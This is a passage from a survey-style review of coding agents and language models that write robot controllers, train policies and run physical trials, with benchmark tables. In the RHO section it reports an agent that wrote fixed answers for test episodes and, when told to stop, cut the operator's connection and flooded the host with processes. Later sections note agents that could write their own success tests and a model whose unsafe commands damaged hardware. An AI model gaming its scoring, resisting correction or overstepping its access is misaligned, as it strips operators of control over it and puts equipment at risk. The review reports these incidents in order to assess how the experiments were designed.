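`find_object` is usually a pretrained neural network, so the program contains learned parts, but nobody trains them for this task. The `if` line checks whether the fingers have closed on something. If they haven't, the program looks again and retries.

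The program also contains a typical bug. It treats the average of the visible points as the cube's centre, but the camera sees only the near faces, so the estimate is slightly off. An agent that prints the coordinates can find the error and correct it by changing one line.

How much the agent has to work out depends on the functions it gets. If it can call a ready-made `pick_up("red cube")`, its program needs only two lines, and whoever wrote that function has already solved most of the task.

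### CaP-X and its human-written programs

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measure how much models depend on such help. Their core benchmark has seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, fitting a nut onto a peg, wiping up a spill, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. The tasks come from a larger collection of 187. The team tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 (the paper lists 13 names), with 100 episodes per task in each of these conditions:

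| Condition | Functions | Object positions | Feedback during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | None |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | None |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Estimated from cameras | None |
| S4 | Low-level, no examples | Estimated from cameras | None |
| M1 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | Printed output and error messages |
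| M2 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | As M1, plus camera images |
| M3 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | As M1, plus a text description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Estimated from cameras | As M3 |

Average success rises with every step from S4 to S1. Crashing code explains only part of the difference.

Error messages and printed output helped most models. Raw camera images made results worse than text alone, and Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely train on code together with images of what the code does to a robot. A text description of the same scene, written by a vision-language model, improved results. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions (M4) than it had in one shot using high-level ones (S2).

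Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote the human programs using the same functions as the models. After debugging, their programs succeeded in 88.5% of episodes on average, which no model matched in one shot.

These programs are a much stronger baseline than the general-purpose training code that ships with a simulator. They are close to the best that experienced people could do on these tasks with these functions, so an agent that beats them has outperformed people at the same job. However, the people could run and correct their code, unlike the one-shot models, so the gap between them reflects a lack of feedback as well as a lack of skill.

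CaP-Agent0, the team's own agent, closes much of the gap without any training. It works in the M4 condition with a library of nine helper functions, and at each turn it generates nine candidate programs and merges them into one. It matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks but never fitted the nut onto the peg. Its average over all seven tasks was 68.3%, 20 points below the human average.

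The comparison favours CaP-Agent0 in two ways. It keeps rewriting its program during the test episode, with up to 66 model calls, whereas the human program runs unaided. The helper functions also come from successful programs for the same seven tasks.

Training can also improve the model that writes the controller. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with success in the simulator as the reward. Its success rate rose from 25% to 80% on lifting a cube and from 4% to 44% on stacking. On a real arm, the trained model lifted the cube in 84% of 25 episodes, compared with 92% for the human-written program. Its programs could transfer to the real arm because they call the same perception and motion functions there as in the simulator.

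### RHO moves the debugging before deployment

A robot can't always wait while a language model rewrites its program. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) does the rewriting before deployment, and the deployed program calls no language model. The program is a repository of several files, such as ones for perception, grasping and error recovery.

At each step of the search, RHO picks an existing repository and gives it to a coding agent, along with a record of the repository's successes and failures. The agent edits the files, runs them in the simulator and submits a new version. RHO normally accepts the version only if it earns more reward than its parent on a small sample of episodes. It keeps several repositories, including ones that are best on only a few episodes, because a repository that is mediocre overall may contain the solution to one hard task. At the end, it deploys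 the repository with the highest average reward on a validation set.

On the CaP-X tasks, RHO succeeded in 490 of 700 episodes and CaP-Agent0 in 478:

| Task (success in %) | RHO | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fit a nut onto a peg | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Hand over between arms | 86 | 20 |
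| Mean | 70.0 | 68.3 |

Elmaaroufi and colleagues call this a new record, but a lead of 12 episodes could easily be chance. The lead also comes entirely from the handover task. On the other six tasks, CaP-Agent0 averages 76% and RHO 67%.

More importantly, RHO's program needs no model calls during the test, while CaP-Agent0 falls to 24% without its feedback loop. The search doesn't seem to have inflated RHO's score, because the chosen repository succeeded in 49 of the 70 episodes available during the search, the same 70% rate as over all 700.

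A single coding-agent session with no limit on internal turns produced programs that succeeded in 13% to 30% of episodes, depending on the model. The best of these sessions used GPT-5.5 and cost $3.19. The full search over 200 generations with the same model cost $2,821, most of which went toward turning a poor program into a decent one.

RHO also did well when conditions changed. Elmaaroufi and colleagues ran the search on ordinary LIBERO tasks and tested the result on LIBERO-PRO, which swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction. RHO succeeded in 45% of 3,000 episodes, CaP-Agent0 in 18%, the VLA π0.5 in 13% and OpenVLA in none. The agents in nanoVLA lost many points under similar but not identical changes. A program that looks up the named object can handle a new position more easily than a network that has learned where the object usually is.

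The search needed strict isolation from the scoring code. In an early run, the team told an agent to stop writing fixed answers for individual episodes. The agent responded by closing the operator's remote connection and flooding the host machine with processes.

### Programs for 28 planning problems

*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of written controllers so far. In task-and-motion planning, what the robot should do depends on what it can reach. To fetch an object from behind others, for instance, the robot must choose which obstacles to move, and each choice changes which movements are possible.

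The study covers 28 simulated environments. An agent gets a task description, access to the simulator but not its source code, and $20 of model usage. It writes one program, which the team tests on 100 new instances with no language model involved. The team ran each method five separate times per environment, so the results also show how much agents vary.

Hand-engineered planners exist for 16 of the environments. People supplied these planners with the relevant facts, actions and motion skills.

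| System | Success, 16 environments with a planner | Success, all 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 82% | 74% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 51% |
| Hand-engineered planners | 47% | |
| Opus 5 with fixed error feedback | | 28% |
| Opus 5, one-shot | | 7% |

In the last two rows, the model had the simulator's source code and still did far worse than the agents without it. Opus 5 reached 84% as an agent with source code. The team switched off the model's extended reasoning in the one-shot and fixed-feedback conditions, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. Still, choosing its own experiments clearly helped the agent. In one run, Opus 5 needed an accurate model of a robot arm but couldn't read the position of the hand. It had the arm hold a cube, moved the arm around and fitted six parameters to the cube's positions, which cut the error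 from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres.

The planners are a weaker baseline than the CaP-X programs. They must compute a new plan for every instance within 60 seconds, and the test includes more objects than the original benchmarks, so some of their failures are probably time-outs. On average they needed 29 seconds per instance, while Opus 5's programs needed 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra's needed 0.5.

Scores sometimes varied extremely between runs. On a shelf-filling task, Opus 5's five programs scored from 0% to 100%, partly because one never identified the correct shelf. GPT-6 Astra's five programs all scored at least 98%.

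Sweeping and pouring many small objects remained hard. GPT-6 Astra reached 3% on a simple sweeping task and 14% on a three-dimensional scooping task. The agents also had exact positions for every object, so these results don't cover cases where positions must be estimated from camera images.

### Stronger models need fewer robotics modules

RLE-Bench has a direct test of how much ready-made robotics software still helps. In one of its families, agents write controllers for five kitchen tasks, such as opening a fridge or moving an object into a drawer, at three levels of support:

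- Level 1 provides camera images, optional depth and the robot's own joint readings.
- Level 2 adds motion functions, camera geometry and two pretrained networks, one for finding objects and one for proposing grasps.
- Level 3 adds the exact positions of objects and furniture.

More support generally raised scores and lowered costs for most models, including the GPT-5.6 and Opus series. GPT-6 Astra already did well at level 1, and more support helped it little and sometimes lowered its score. Ma and colleagues suggest that external modules can interfere with a strong model's own perception. Astra also had less room to improve, and its small losses may be noise because each level has only 25 test episodes per model.

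*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It gives agents ordinary camera images but no depth data, object detectors or grasp proposals, so they have to match points across images and work out positions from them. On 25 RoboTwin tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex succeeded in 73% of attempts, Claude Opus 5 in at most 49%, and the weakest system in 3%. Each task used a single fixed scene, so the scores don't measure how well the agents handle new arrangements.

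The dependence on human-made functions in CaP-X may therefore have been mostly a limitation of 2025 models.

### General models at the controls

A language model can also choose each movement itself instead of writing a program. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on RoboDojo, a simulated two-arm benchmark with 42 tasks. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and outputs a target position for one or both grippers. Conventional software then plans the movement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of episodes on average, while the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard in September 2026 reached 19.3%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash scored below 2% with the same interface.

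The averages hide very different strengths:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy for that type |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended or specified in language | 31% | 4% |
| Generalisation | 31% | 17% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% |
| Long sequences | 8% | 32% |
| Precision | 4% | 20% |

GPT-6 Astra arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of episodes, and no trained policy ever did. It almost never built a tower, but the best trained policy built one in 79% of episodes. The language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the trained policies with it.

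Trained policies improved quickly in the following weeks. In a November 2026 meta-analysis, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, place 44 policies from four benchmarks on one scale, similar to chess ratings. Their model for the expected score $P$ of policy $m$ on task $t$ is

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = 10^{(\mu_m + \gamma_{ms} - \beta_t)/400}$$

where $\mu_m$ is the policy's general capability, $\gamma_{ms}$ is an adjustment for the benchmark setting and $\beta_t$ is the difficulty of the task. Policies that ran on several benchmarks link the scales together.

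GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth, although its 95% interval is consistent with any rank from third to tenth. The leader, a VLA called WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, is 125 points ahead, which corresponds to about twice the odds of success on a typical task. GPT-5.5, released five months before GPT-6 Astra, ranks 39th.

Anthropic reports a RoboDojo score of 65% for Claude Fable 5.2, which may already put it ahead of the leader, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, at 42%. Yang and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because Anthropic has published no results for individual tasks. The prompt and harness can also affect such a score a lot. In November, RoboDojo's organisers introduced rules for language-model entries and stopped ranking those that break them, for example by putting solution guides in the prompt.

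Results on physical arms are weaker but improving fast. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine models control of a real two-arm robot for six tasks, with at most 40 actions per episode. The best models scored 45% to 48%, mostly for partial progress, since they seldom finished a task. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled every 54 days, the fastest rate of work rose 4.4-fold and the lowest cost per completed step fell 6.2-fold. The score can't keep doubling for long, because one more doubling would bring it close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra graded all the episodes, including its own.

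### Will robots still need trained policies?

These results could mean that policy training will matter less. GPT-6 Astra matched the best trained policies with no robot training, and it is strongest where those policies are weakest. A company that wants a robot to follow varied instructions might therefore do better to wait for the next general model than to collect demonstrations. Benchmarks such as nanoVLA would then be measuring a skill that fewer companies need.

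The other reading is that trained policies will remain necessary because of speed, cost and precision. GPT-6 Astra was the fastest of the nine systems on CodeActionBench, with a median of 477 seconds per attempt. The humanoid controllers in RLE-Bench have to act 50 times a second. Ma and colleagues argue that direct control does not scale to dexterous manipulation or fast locomotion, and GPT-6 Astra's failures with moving objects on a conveyor belt are consistent with that. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robot arms after the model issued unsafe commands and damaged hardware.

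Speed is a good argument against having a language model choose every movement, but a weaker one against written controllers. In Merler and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's programs took 1.3 milliseconds per action in environments where both models wrote perfect programs. A better argument for training is that written programs did badly at contact tasks, namely sweeping and scooping small objects and fitting a nut onto a peg, where small errors in position or force determine the outcome.

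Which approach is cheaper depends on how often the robot repeats the task. In CodeActionBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash cost about $0.69 per attempt, so RHO's $2,821 search would pay for about 4,000 attempts. A robot that does one job per minute would make that many in under three days. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. If model fees fell another 6.2-fold and the search price didn't change, the break-even point would rise to about 25,000 attempts, or more than two weeks of work. A finished policy would still be cheaper for a robot on a production line, but it might never pay for itself on a robot that gets a different instruction every hour.

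An agent can also combine the two approaches, as GPT-6 Astra did in the Embodied First Exam's soccer match.

No published benchmark compares agents that train policies with agents that write controllers on the same tasks under equal conditions. RoboTwin would be a practical place to start because RoboCoach-Bench and nanoVLA already use it for trained policies, and CodeActionBench uses it for written controllers. The comparison would need to give every agent the same hidden scenes and development budget, and to record how much time and money each finished policy needs per episode.

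## Trials on physical robots

Nearly all the training results above come from simulators. After each episode, a simulator puts the cube back on the table, and it reads the cube's exact position to decide whether the policy succeeded. With a physical robot, someone has to do both jobs by hand or build equipment and software for them.

### What hardware adds to a test

Li and colleagues' survey of physical testing lists several ways it is harder than software testing. Version control can restore a program but not the objects on a table, so every task needs its own reset procedure. That procedure also determines which failures the test can reveal, because if it always returns objects to convenient starting positions, the policy is never tested on awkward ones.

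Friction, contact and sensor noise differ between physical trials, and parts wear, so the same policy can succeed in one trial and fail in another. A bad command can also break the gripper or the object, as happened when GPT-6 Astra steered real arms directly. Physical trials take robot time and often a person's attention, so hardware tests tend to have ten or twenty episodes, while a simulator could run thousands.

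### RoboCoach in two laboratories

Lei and colleagues tested RoboCoach on four physical tasks against configurations that engineers had prepared with the same compute budget. In the first laboratory, both sides started from the VLA π0.5 and fine-tuned it for nine hours on eight GPUs. Most of the training data there was simulated, with 300 simulated trajectories and 30 real ones for the banana task, for example. The second laboratory used 90 real trajectories and no simulated ones.

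| Task | Laboratory | Simulation, reference | Simulation, agent | Real robot, reference | Real robot, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 1 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Stack cubes | 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Put a container on a plate | 2 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 2 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Mean success rate | | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

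The agent did better than the reference on all four tasks, but the result on any single task is weak evidence. For cube stacking, the 95% interval for the success rate is 0.11 to 0.60 for the reference and 0.24 to 0.76 for the agent. Two policies that both succeed 40% of the time would differ by two or more successes in about half of ten-episode comparisons.

Across all tasks, the reference policy succeeded in 32 of 56 episodes and the agent's policy in 42 of 56, a lead of 18 percentage points for the agent (95% interval about 1 to 35). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, it is fairer to compare the policies within each task and then combine the results, which lowers the p-value to about 0.04. Both p-values are borderline. The trials would have needed about 106 episodes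 per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Most of the evidence comes from the second laboratory, where the agent led 33 to 26 out of 36. This result provides little evidence about sim-to-real transfer (running a policy developed in simulation on a physical robot), because those policies were fine-tuned only on real data. The first laboratory did test transfer, and the agent led 9 to 6 out of 20 there, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

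During fine-tuning in both laboratories, the agent also received observations from physical rollouts, including wrist-camera video, and used them to choose its next configuration. Lei and colleagues don't say how many of these rollouts it received, or whether the engineers had as many. They write that the agent kept its best-performing checkpoint, although the rule in the first laboratory was to test the latest one. If success on the real robot determined which checkpoint to keep, the final test should have used new episodes.

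### HARBOR loses about a quarter of its success on the real robot

In a second test of transfer, Li and colleagues ran each policy from HARBOR's comparison of four simulators ten times on real hardware. There were four tasks, so each simulator had 40 attempts.

| Simulator used for training | Mean success in simulation | Successes on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | 95% | 28 of 40 |
| ManiSkill | 88% | 25 of 40 |
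| Genesis | 91% | 25 of 40 |
| MJLab | 34% | 3 of 40 |

For the first three simulators combined, success fell from 91% in simulation to 65% on physical robots. 65% is a good result given that most of these policies came from code an agent wrote from a task description. The trials included no human-built policy for comparison, so they can't show whether an engineer's policy would have lost less.

In the box task, the policy trained in MJLab lifted the box in every simulated episode but in only two of ten real attempts. Policies trained in the other three simulators together succeeded in 24 of 30 real attempts. HARBOR had trouble with MJLab's physics settings, so the MJLab policy had probably learned to lift a box that behaved differently from the real one.

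People helped transfer the policies to the physical robots. They recorded movements of the real robot, and HARBOR searched for simulator settings that reproduced them. People also gave feedback on how widely to vary quantities such as object mass, and connected the policies to the robots by hand.

### ENPIRE develops policies on the robot itself

An agent can avoid the transfer problem by experimenting on physical robots. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for such experiments, built at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. It ran on eight identical stations, each with two arms, at least three cameras, a workstation with one GPU, and its own coding agent.

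ENPIRE has four modules, whose initials make up the name:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Environment (EN) | Resets the scene, enforces safety limits and decides whether an attempt succeeded |
| Policy improvement (PI) | Lets the agent edit the training code and start training |
| Rollout (R) | Runs the policy on one or more robots and records what happens |
| Evolution (E) | Lets agents analyse results, adopt one another's ideas and abandon poor ones |

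In the first of two stages, an agent builds the environment module with human help. In the second, the environment stays fixed while agents improve the policy without human help.

Inserting a pin into a 4-millimetre hole shows how this works:

1. A person describes the task. The reward is 1 if the pin is fully inserted and held in place, and 0 otherwise.
2. The agent writes the reset code from ready-made functions for finding objects in images, estimating their position and planning collision-free movements. The robot picks up a pin and holds it above the hole.
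3. The agent writes the success test. It combines the alignment of the pin in the camera image, the depth of insertion calculated from the arm's joints, and the force at the gripper.
4. The reset code and success test become functions that agents can call but not change.
5. An agent receives the goal of succeeding in every episode across windows of 50 consecutive episodes. It reads the literature, picks a training method and edits the code.
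6. The robot runs the policy, the success test scores each attempt, and the agent uses the logs and video to decide on its next change.

The reset positions the pin above the hole before every episode, so the trained policy is responsible only for the insertion. This is a sensible use of robot time, because the insertion is the hard part. But the success rate doesn't measure whether a learned policy could do the whole job, and a badly grasped pin matters only if the reset code lets the episode start with one.

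The agents tried behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning and combinations of the two. Their most useful reported change to the method was to add an imitation term to reinforcement learning, which in its usual form gives the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{BC}}(\theta)$$

The second part penalises the policy for moving away from demonstrated actions, with strength $\lambda$. This keeps the policy near movements known to work while it explores. It raised the team's average by 10.8 points. Halving the batch size later added 0.9 points, and compensating for errors in the arm's controller added 1.3.

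These gains are hard to interpret. The average uses each agent's best success rate so far, so it can't fall, and lucky tests push it up. In the timeline on NVIDIA's project web page, *ENPIRE*, the largest single gain, 12.5 points, is labelled "Re-evaluate". If eight agents took part, one agent's best score going from 0 to 100% would raise the average by exactly that amount.

The "autonomous" agents relied on people to build the stations, record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, set the accuracy and speed required to pass the success test, and judge the environment code. People also supplied the training code, which came from an earlier system by the same lead author that could mix human demonstrations with the robot's own experience. Xiao and colleagues write that the agents reached 100% on pin insertion faster than "a frontier human-in-the-loop method". That method is the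 same earlier system, so the agents had its code to build on.

The stations can run unattended because the hardware limits damage. The gripper applies a bounded force, so a misaligned pin stalls the arm without breaking anything, and leaving the safe region ends the episode as a failure. The agents have much more freedom. Although they work inside a sandbox, they have unrestricted internet access, and no human approves their individual commands.

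### What the 99% success rate counts

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks such as Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. An episode counts as a success if the robot completes the task in one rollout with up to eight retries. The team specifies up to eight retries per subtask on a later version of the project page, reposted as *Enpire*.

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

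$$1-(1-p)^8$$

This reaches 99% at $p = 0.44$. A policy that fails more often than it succeeds could therefore score 99%.

The team objects to this reading because the retries are not independent samples. The robot sees the result of each failure and has to recover from it. According to the page, a policy with a 13% success rate would stay near 13% without the ability to recover. That would be true if the policy always failed from the same positions, but if its failures were mostly random, eight attempts would raise its success rate to 67%.

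Success with retries is a reasonable measure for deployment. A factory operator may not care if a pin goes in on the third try, as long as the robot is fast enough and damages nothing. But the measure isn't comparable with RoboCoach's or HARBOR's success rates, and it would be more informative alongside the first-attempt success rate and the average number of retries.

Xiao and colleagues don't give the number of episodes behind the 99% figure. It can't come from 50 episodes of a single task, because 49 successes would be 98%. The only count they give is the target for pin insertion, 50 successes in a row. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has an 8% chance of succeeding in all of its first 50 episodes. If testing continues until the policy succeeds 50 times in a row, it will take 240 episodes on average.

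### Eight robots are faster but less efficient

With eight robots and eight agents, ENPIRE reached the target sooner than with one of each:

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Robot-hours, one robot | Robot-hours, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | More than 1.5 | About 5 |

The speed-up is a little over twofold, but it takes about three times as much robot time. Xiao and colleagues propose two metrics to explain such losses in efficiency. Mean Robot Utilization is the share of research time during which a robot is running an experiment. Mean Token Utilization is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) the fleet uses per minute.

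Robot utilisation fell as the fleet grew, because agents spent more time reading about one another's work. Token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, but rose sharply at eight. The total tokens needed to produce a successful policy grew much faster than the time needed fell. A larger fleet may still be worthwhile for a laboratory with idle robots and a deadline.

The two metrics measure activity rather than progress, so a robot that repeats a useless experiment all day has a utilisation near 100%. The comparison also doesn't show how much the agents gained from sharing ideas through Git, the version-control system that connects the stations. Eight agents working separately would also tend to find a good policy sooner than one, because they try more things. Testing eight agents that can't see one another's code would separate the two effects.

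A smaller experiment on an easier version of Push-T varied the agent's access to visual information. GPT-5.5 in Codex first succeeded after 55 minutes when it could view images directly, 72 minutes when it had no vision, and 99 minutes when it had to query a separate vision model. As with the video summaries in RoboCoach, a second-hand description of the scene was of limited use, and here the repeated calls seem to have taken more time than they saved.

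### What carried over from simulation

All three coding agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot, as The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports and the paper confirms. In simulation, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took about twice as long.

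The agents in this experiment wrote control programs and did not train networks, so the result doesn't show that agents which train policies fail two times out of three. Xiao and colleagues blame the failures on friction, contact and other conditions that change between trials, so for later tasks they encouraged agents to combine written programs with training. The result also shows that the 99% score, reported for Push-T among other tasks, describes the best policies the project produced, not what a typical agent achieves.

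The team also tested ENPIRE in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, where it outperformed both Nvidia's own GR00T VLA and the CaP-X method, in which an agent writes a program without this kind of search. One successful strategy used detection and motion planning to place the gripper above an object before the VLA took over for the grasp. The agents later used the same strategy on a real robot to pick up scissors and cut a zip tie. A strategy like this is less sensitive to friction and lighting than a trained network.

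The RoboCasa comparison was careful to test every method on the same 40 episodes per task, with identical starting states and no access to the simulator's hidden information. But 40 episodes leave an uncertainty of about 15 points either way. The smaller diagnostic tests also drew from those 40 episodes, so some tuning may have used episodes that later counted toward the results. Neither rival had a comparable period of improvement, so the result mostly shows that searching for a better program helps.

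Perception also limited the agents' programs. The segmentation model correctly found 10 of 20 kitchen objects in low-resolution images and 14 in sharper ones. The number rose to 17 when the agent rewrote the search terms, for example from "saucepan lid" to "lid".

### When the agent writes its own success test

RLE-Bench keeps the verifier in a container that the agent can't reach, whereas in ENPIRE an agent writes the success test that later scores the policies. An agent that misunderstands the task could put the same mistake into both the test and the policy, and the score would look perfect.

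ENPIRE has three main protections for the agent's test of whether a policy succeeded. People label a set of successes and failures, and the test must meet their accuracy requirements on this set. The agent may study its errors but may not train on the set or change how accuracy is calculated. The finished test is then frozen, so the agent can't loosen it when a policy does badly. The test for a fastened zip tie also requires two cameras to agree that the strap passes through the head, because a strap lying in front of the head can look inserted from one side.

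Freezing the success test prevents tampering, but it also preserves any error that the labelled examples missed. Those examples come from a few minutes of recording made before the policy search. The search can lead the robot into situations that nobody recorded, such as a pin jammed at an angle but at the right depth and force. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the success test is also the reward, so if a jammed pin passes, training will produce more jammed pins.

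Retries increase the effect of errors as well. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, and each acceptance ends the episode as a success. With eight independent attempts, a policy that never succeeds would score

$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$$

At an error rate of 5%, it would score 34%. The opposite error is also harmful, since a robot that does not detect its success may try again and undo it.

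Success tests written by people can also be wrong. Li and colleagues' survey cites an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One checker counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. These checkers could read the exact position of every object, which a camera-based test can't do.

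A separate reviewer can catch some of these mistakes. The survey describes PyRUA-DataFarm, a system that generates robot demonstrations. One agent role writes the success test, and the system freezes it before another role writes the controller. A reviewer independent of both then checks every episode before it enters the dataset. ENPIRE could add a similar check at the end, where it matters most. Xiao and colleagues describe no human recount of the episodes behind the 99%, but their stations record video of every rollout. If people watched 100 randomly chosen episodes that passed the test and found no mistakes, the share of false successes would probably be below 3%.

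## Reports of single projects and trials with human teams

People did much of the preparation behind ENPIRE's success rate. Detailed accounts of single projects describe this kind of work, as well as the failed attempts that a final score doesn't show. Trials with human teams measure whether people get more done with an agent than without one, which the benchmarks covered so far don't measure.

### Seventy experiments on a walking robot

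*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a project in which Claude trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands over rough ground. Claude worked in OpenCode, a coding environment with access to files and a terminal, and ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds on four GPUs. A person usually set the topic of each phase with a brief instruction, such as tuning two training methods or consulting a public reference implementation. Claude read the logs, edited the rewards and terrain, launched the jobs and killed those that hung.

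Much of the work was fixing the simulator, because training runs on rough ground kept freezing. Claude tried fewer parallel robots, other starting positions and larger buffers in the physics engine, but the freezes continued. In round six it switched to smoother terrain without boxes or stairs, and long runs finished. Khandelwal and Gupta treat the boxes and stairs as the practical root cause. That diagnosis was at best incomplete, because some later runs on the smoother terrain also froze. Round 11 was the first in which every run finished.

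The best velocity error fell from 0.38 in round 3 to 0.263 in round 12, when the robot stayed upright throughout 97% of episodes. The switch also made the task easier, so some of that improvement may come from the easier ground.

Total reward is an even worse measure of progress. It rose about 16-fold by round eight, but Claude had changed the reward formula during those rounds, a problem Khandelwal and Gupta point out. One later run had the highest reward they list, 174, because its formula gave more weight to following the commanded speed, yet its velocity error was 0.282.

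Claude drew at least one lesson too broadly. In round seven it ported four reward terms from public code and tried strong penalties for bad posture and hard contact, and the robot fell over immediately. It then backed off from strong penalties in general. By round 11, the best configuration used the same posture penalties as the failed run, but with more reward for following commands and apparently a tenth of the contact penalty. As in RoboCoach's first logged round, several things had changed at once, so it was unclear which one caused the failure.

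The late improvement from 0.271 to 0.263 is also less certain than it looks. Khandelwal and Gupta write that the best result was independently reproduced five times, and they name three runs. For two of these, they give both reward and velocity error, and the two runs match to every printed digit. Runs with different random seeds would rarely agree so closely, so these were probably repeats with the same seed. Such repeats show that the code is repeatable, but they don't rule out that the improvement was luck.

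### Six weeks on a cable-insertion controller

Comsysto Reply's *Coding a Classical Robot Controller in the Age of Coding Agents* describes how two people, working alongside their day jobs, used coding agents in a robotics competition in April and May 2026. A simulated industrial arm had to plug fibre-optic connectors into ports on a board whose layout varied. The team chose to write a control program instead of training a policy. It finished 65th of 160 with a score of 112.75. Its best internal score was 151.71, which the team considers a peak rather than its normal level.

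The agent helped most with the tools around the controller. It built benchmark scripts, logging, and image overlays that showed which part of the board the program had mistaken for a port. It also taught the team the vocabulary of a field they didn't work in every day.

At first, the agent could improve the controller by itself by repeatedly editing, benchmarking and analysing it. This stopped working once the remaining failures depended on how vision, contact and the flexible cable interacted. Improvements to one part often disappeared when the whole program ran. The team described the agent as "much worse at deciding whether the direction itself should survive", and it kept refining approaches that the team should have dropped.

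It also made wrong assumptions about contact and geometry, and often failed to notice that it lacked information. The team repeatedly had to supply simulator details, sensor orientations and connector dimensions.

In the quadruped project, Claude did move most of its effort away from a failing training method, HIM. Robots trained with HIM stood still and never advanced to harder terrain, so their terrain level stayed at exactly zero in run after run. That was much clearer evidence than a failed insertion, which could be due to the camera, the approach, the contact or the cable. But HIM is a published method for legged robots, so the project's version may have had a bug that Claude never found.

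Comsysto Reply concludes that agents speed up writing code much more than they speed up testing it. Both team members shared one rented machine, so one often had to wait for a long benchmark to finish before trying an idea. If a project spends 40% of its time writing code and 60% testing it, writing the code instantly would make the project only 1.7 times faster.

These two projects are mainly useful for showing what can go wrong and where people had to help. They can't show how often agents succeed, because teams are more likely to write up a project that made progress. They also can't show what the agent contributed, because nobody did the same work without one. Comsysto Reply's team reconstructed its account partly from archived agent sessions. If more teams published such sessions, outsiders could count how often a person intervened.

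### Connecting policies and benchmarks that already exist

Robotics researchers also spend a lot of time getting existing software to work together. A policy and a benchmark may need incompatible software versions, use different names for the same camera image, or use different numbers to close the gripper. *Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness whose agents put each policy and each benchmark in its own container and connect them through one message format. Ten policies and six benchmarks then need 16 wrappers instead of 60 adapters.

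Their first test checks whether wrapped policies reproduce published scores. Over 16 pairs of policy and benchmark, the average difference was 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 3.8. Two of the pairs are hard to interpret because the paper lists ALOHA as a simulated benchmark, but the published ALOHA scores come from physical robots that folded clothes and put objects in pots.

The second test measures whether an agent can build a missing connection between a repository and a benchmark. Jin and colleagues took three repositories that supported a given benchmark, removed that support and asked an agent to restore it, which let them check the result against a known score. They ran ten trials per repository-benchmark pair in each condition.

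| System | Evaluation ran | Score matched the reference | Agent time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, Opus 4.7 | 100% | 95.4% | 16.5 min | $5.10 |
| Nautilus, Opus 4.7 | 100% | 98.7% | 23.9 min | $6.36 |
| Plain agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 93.2% | 14.4 min | $5.19 |
| Nautilus, Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.0% | 17.0 min | $4.76 |

The percentages probably average a finer score than success or failure, because the figures for single pairs include 91.2%, which can't be the share of successes in ten trials.

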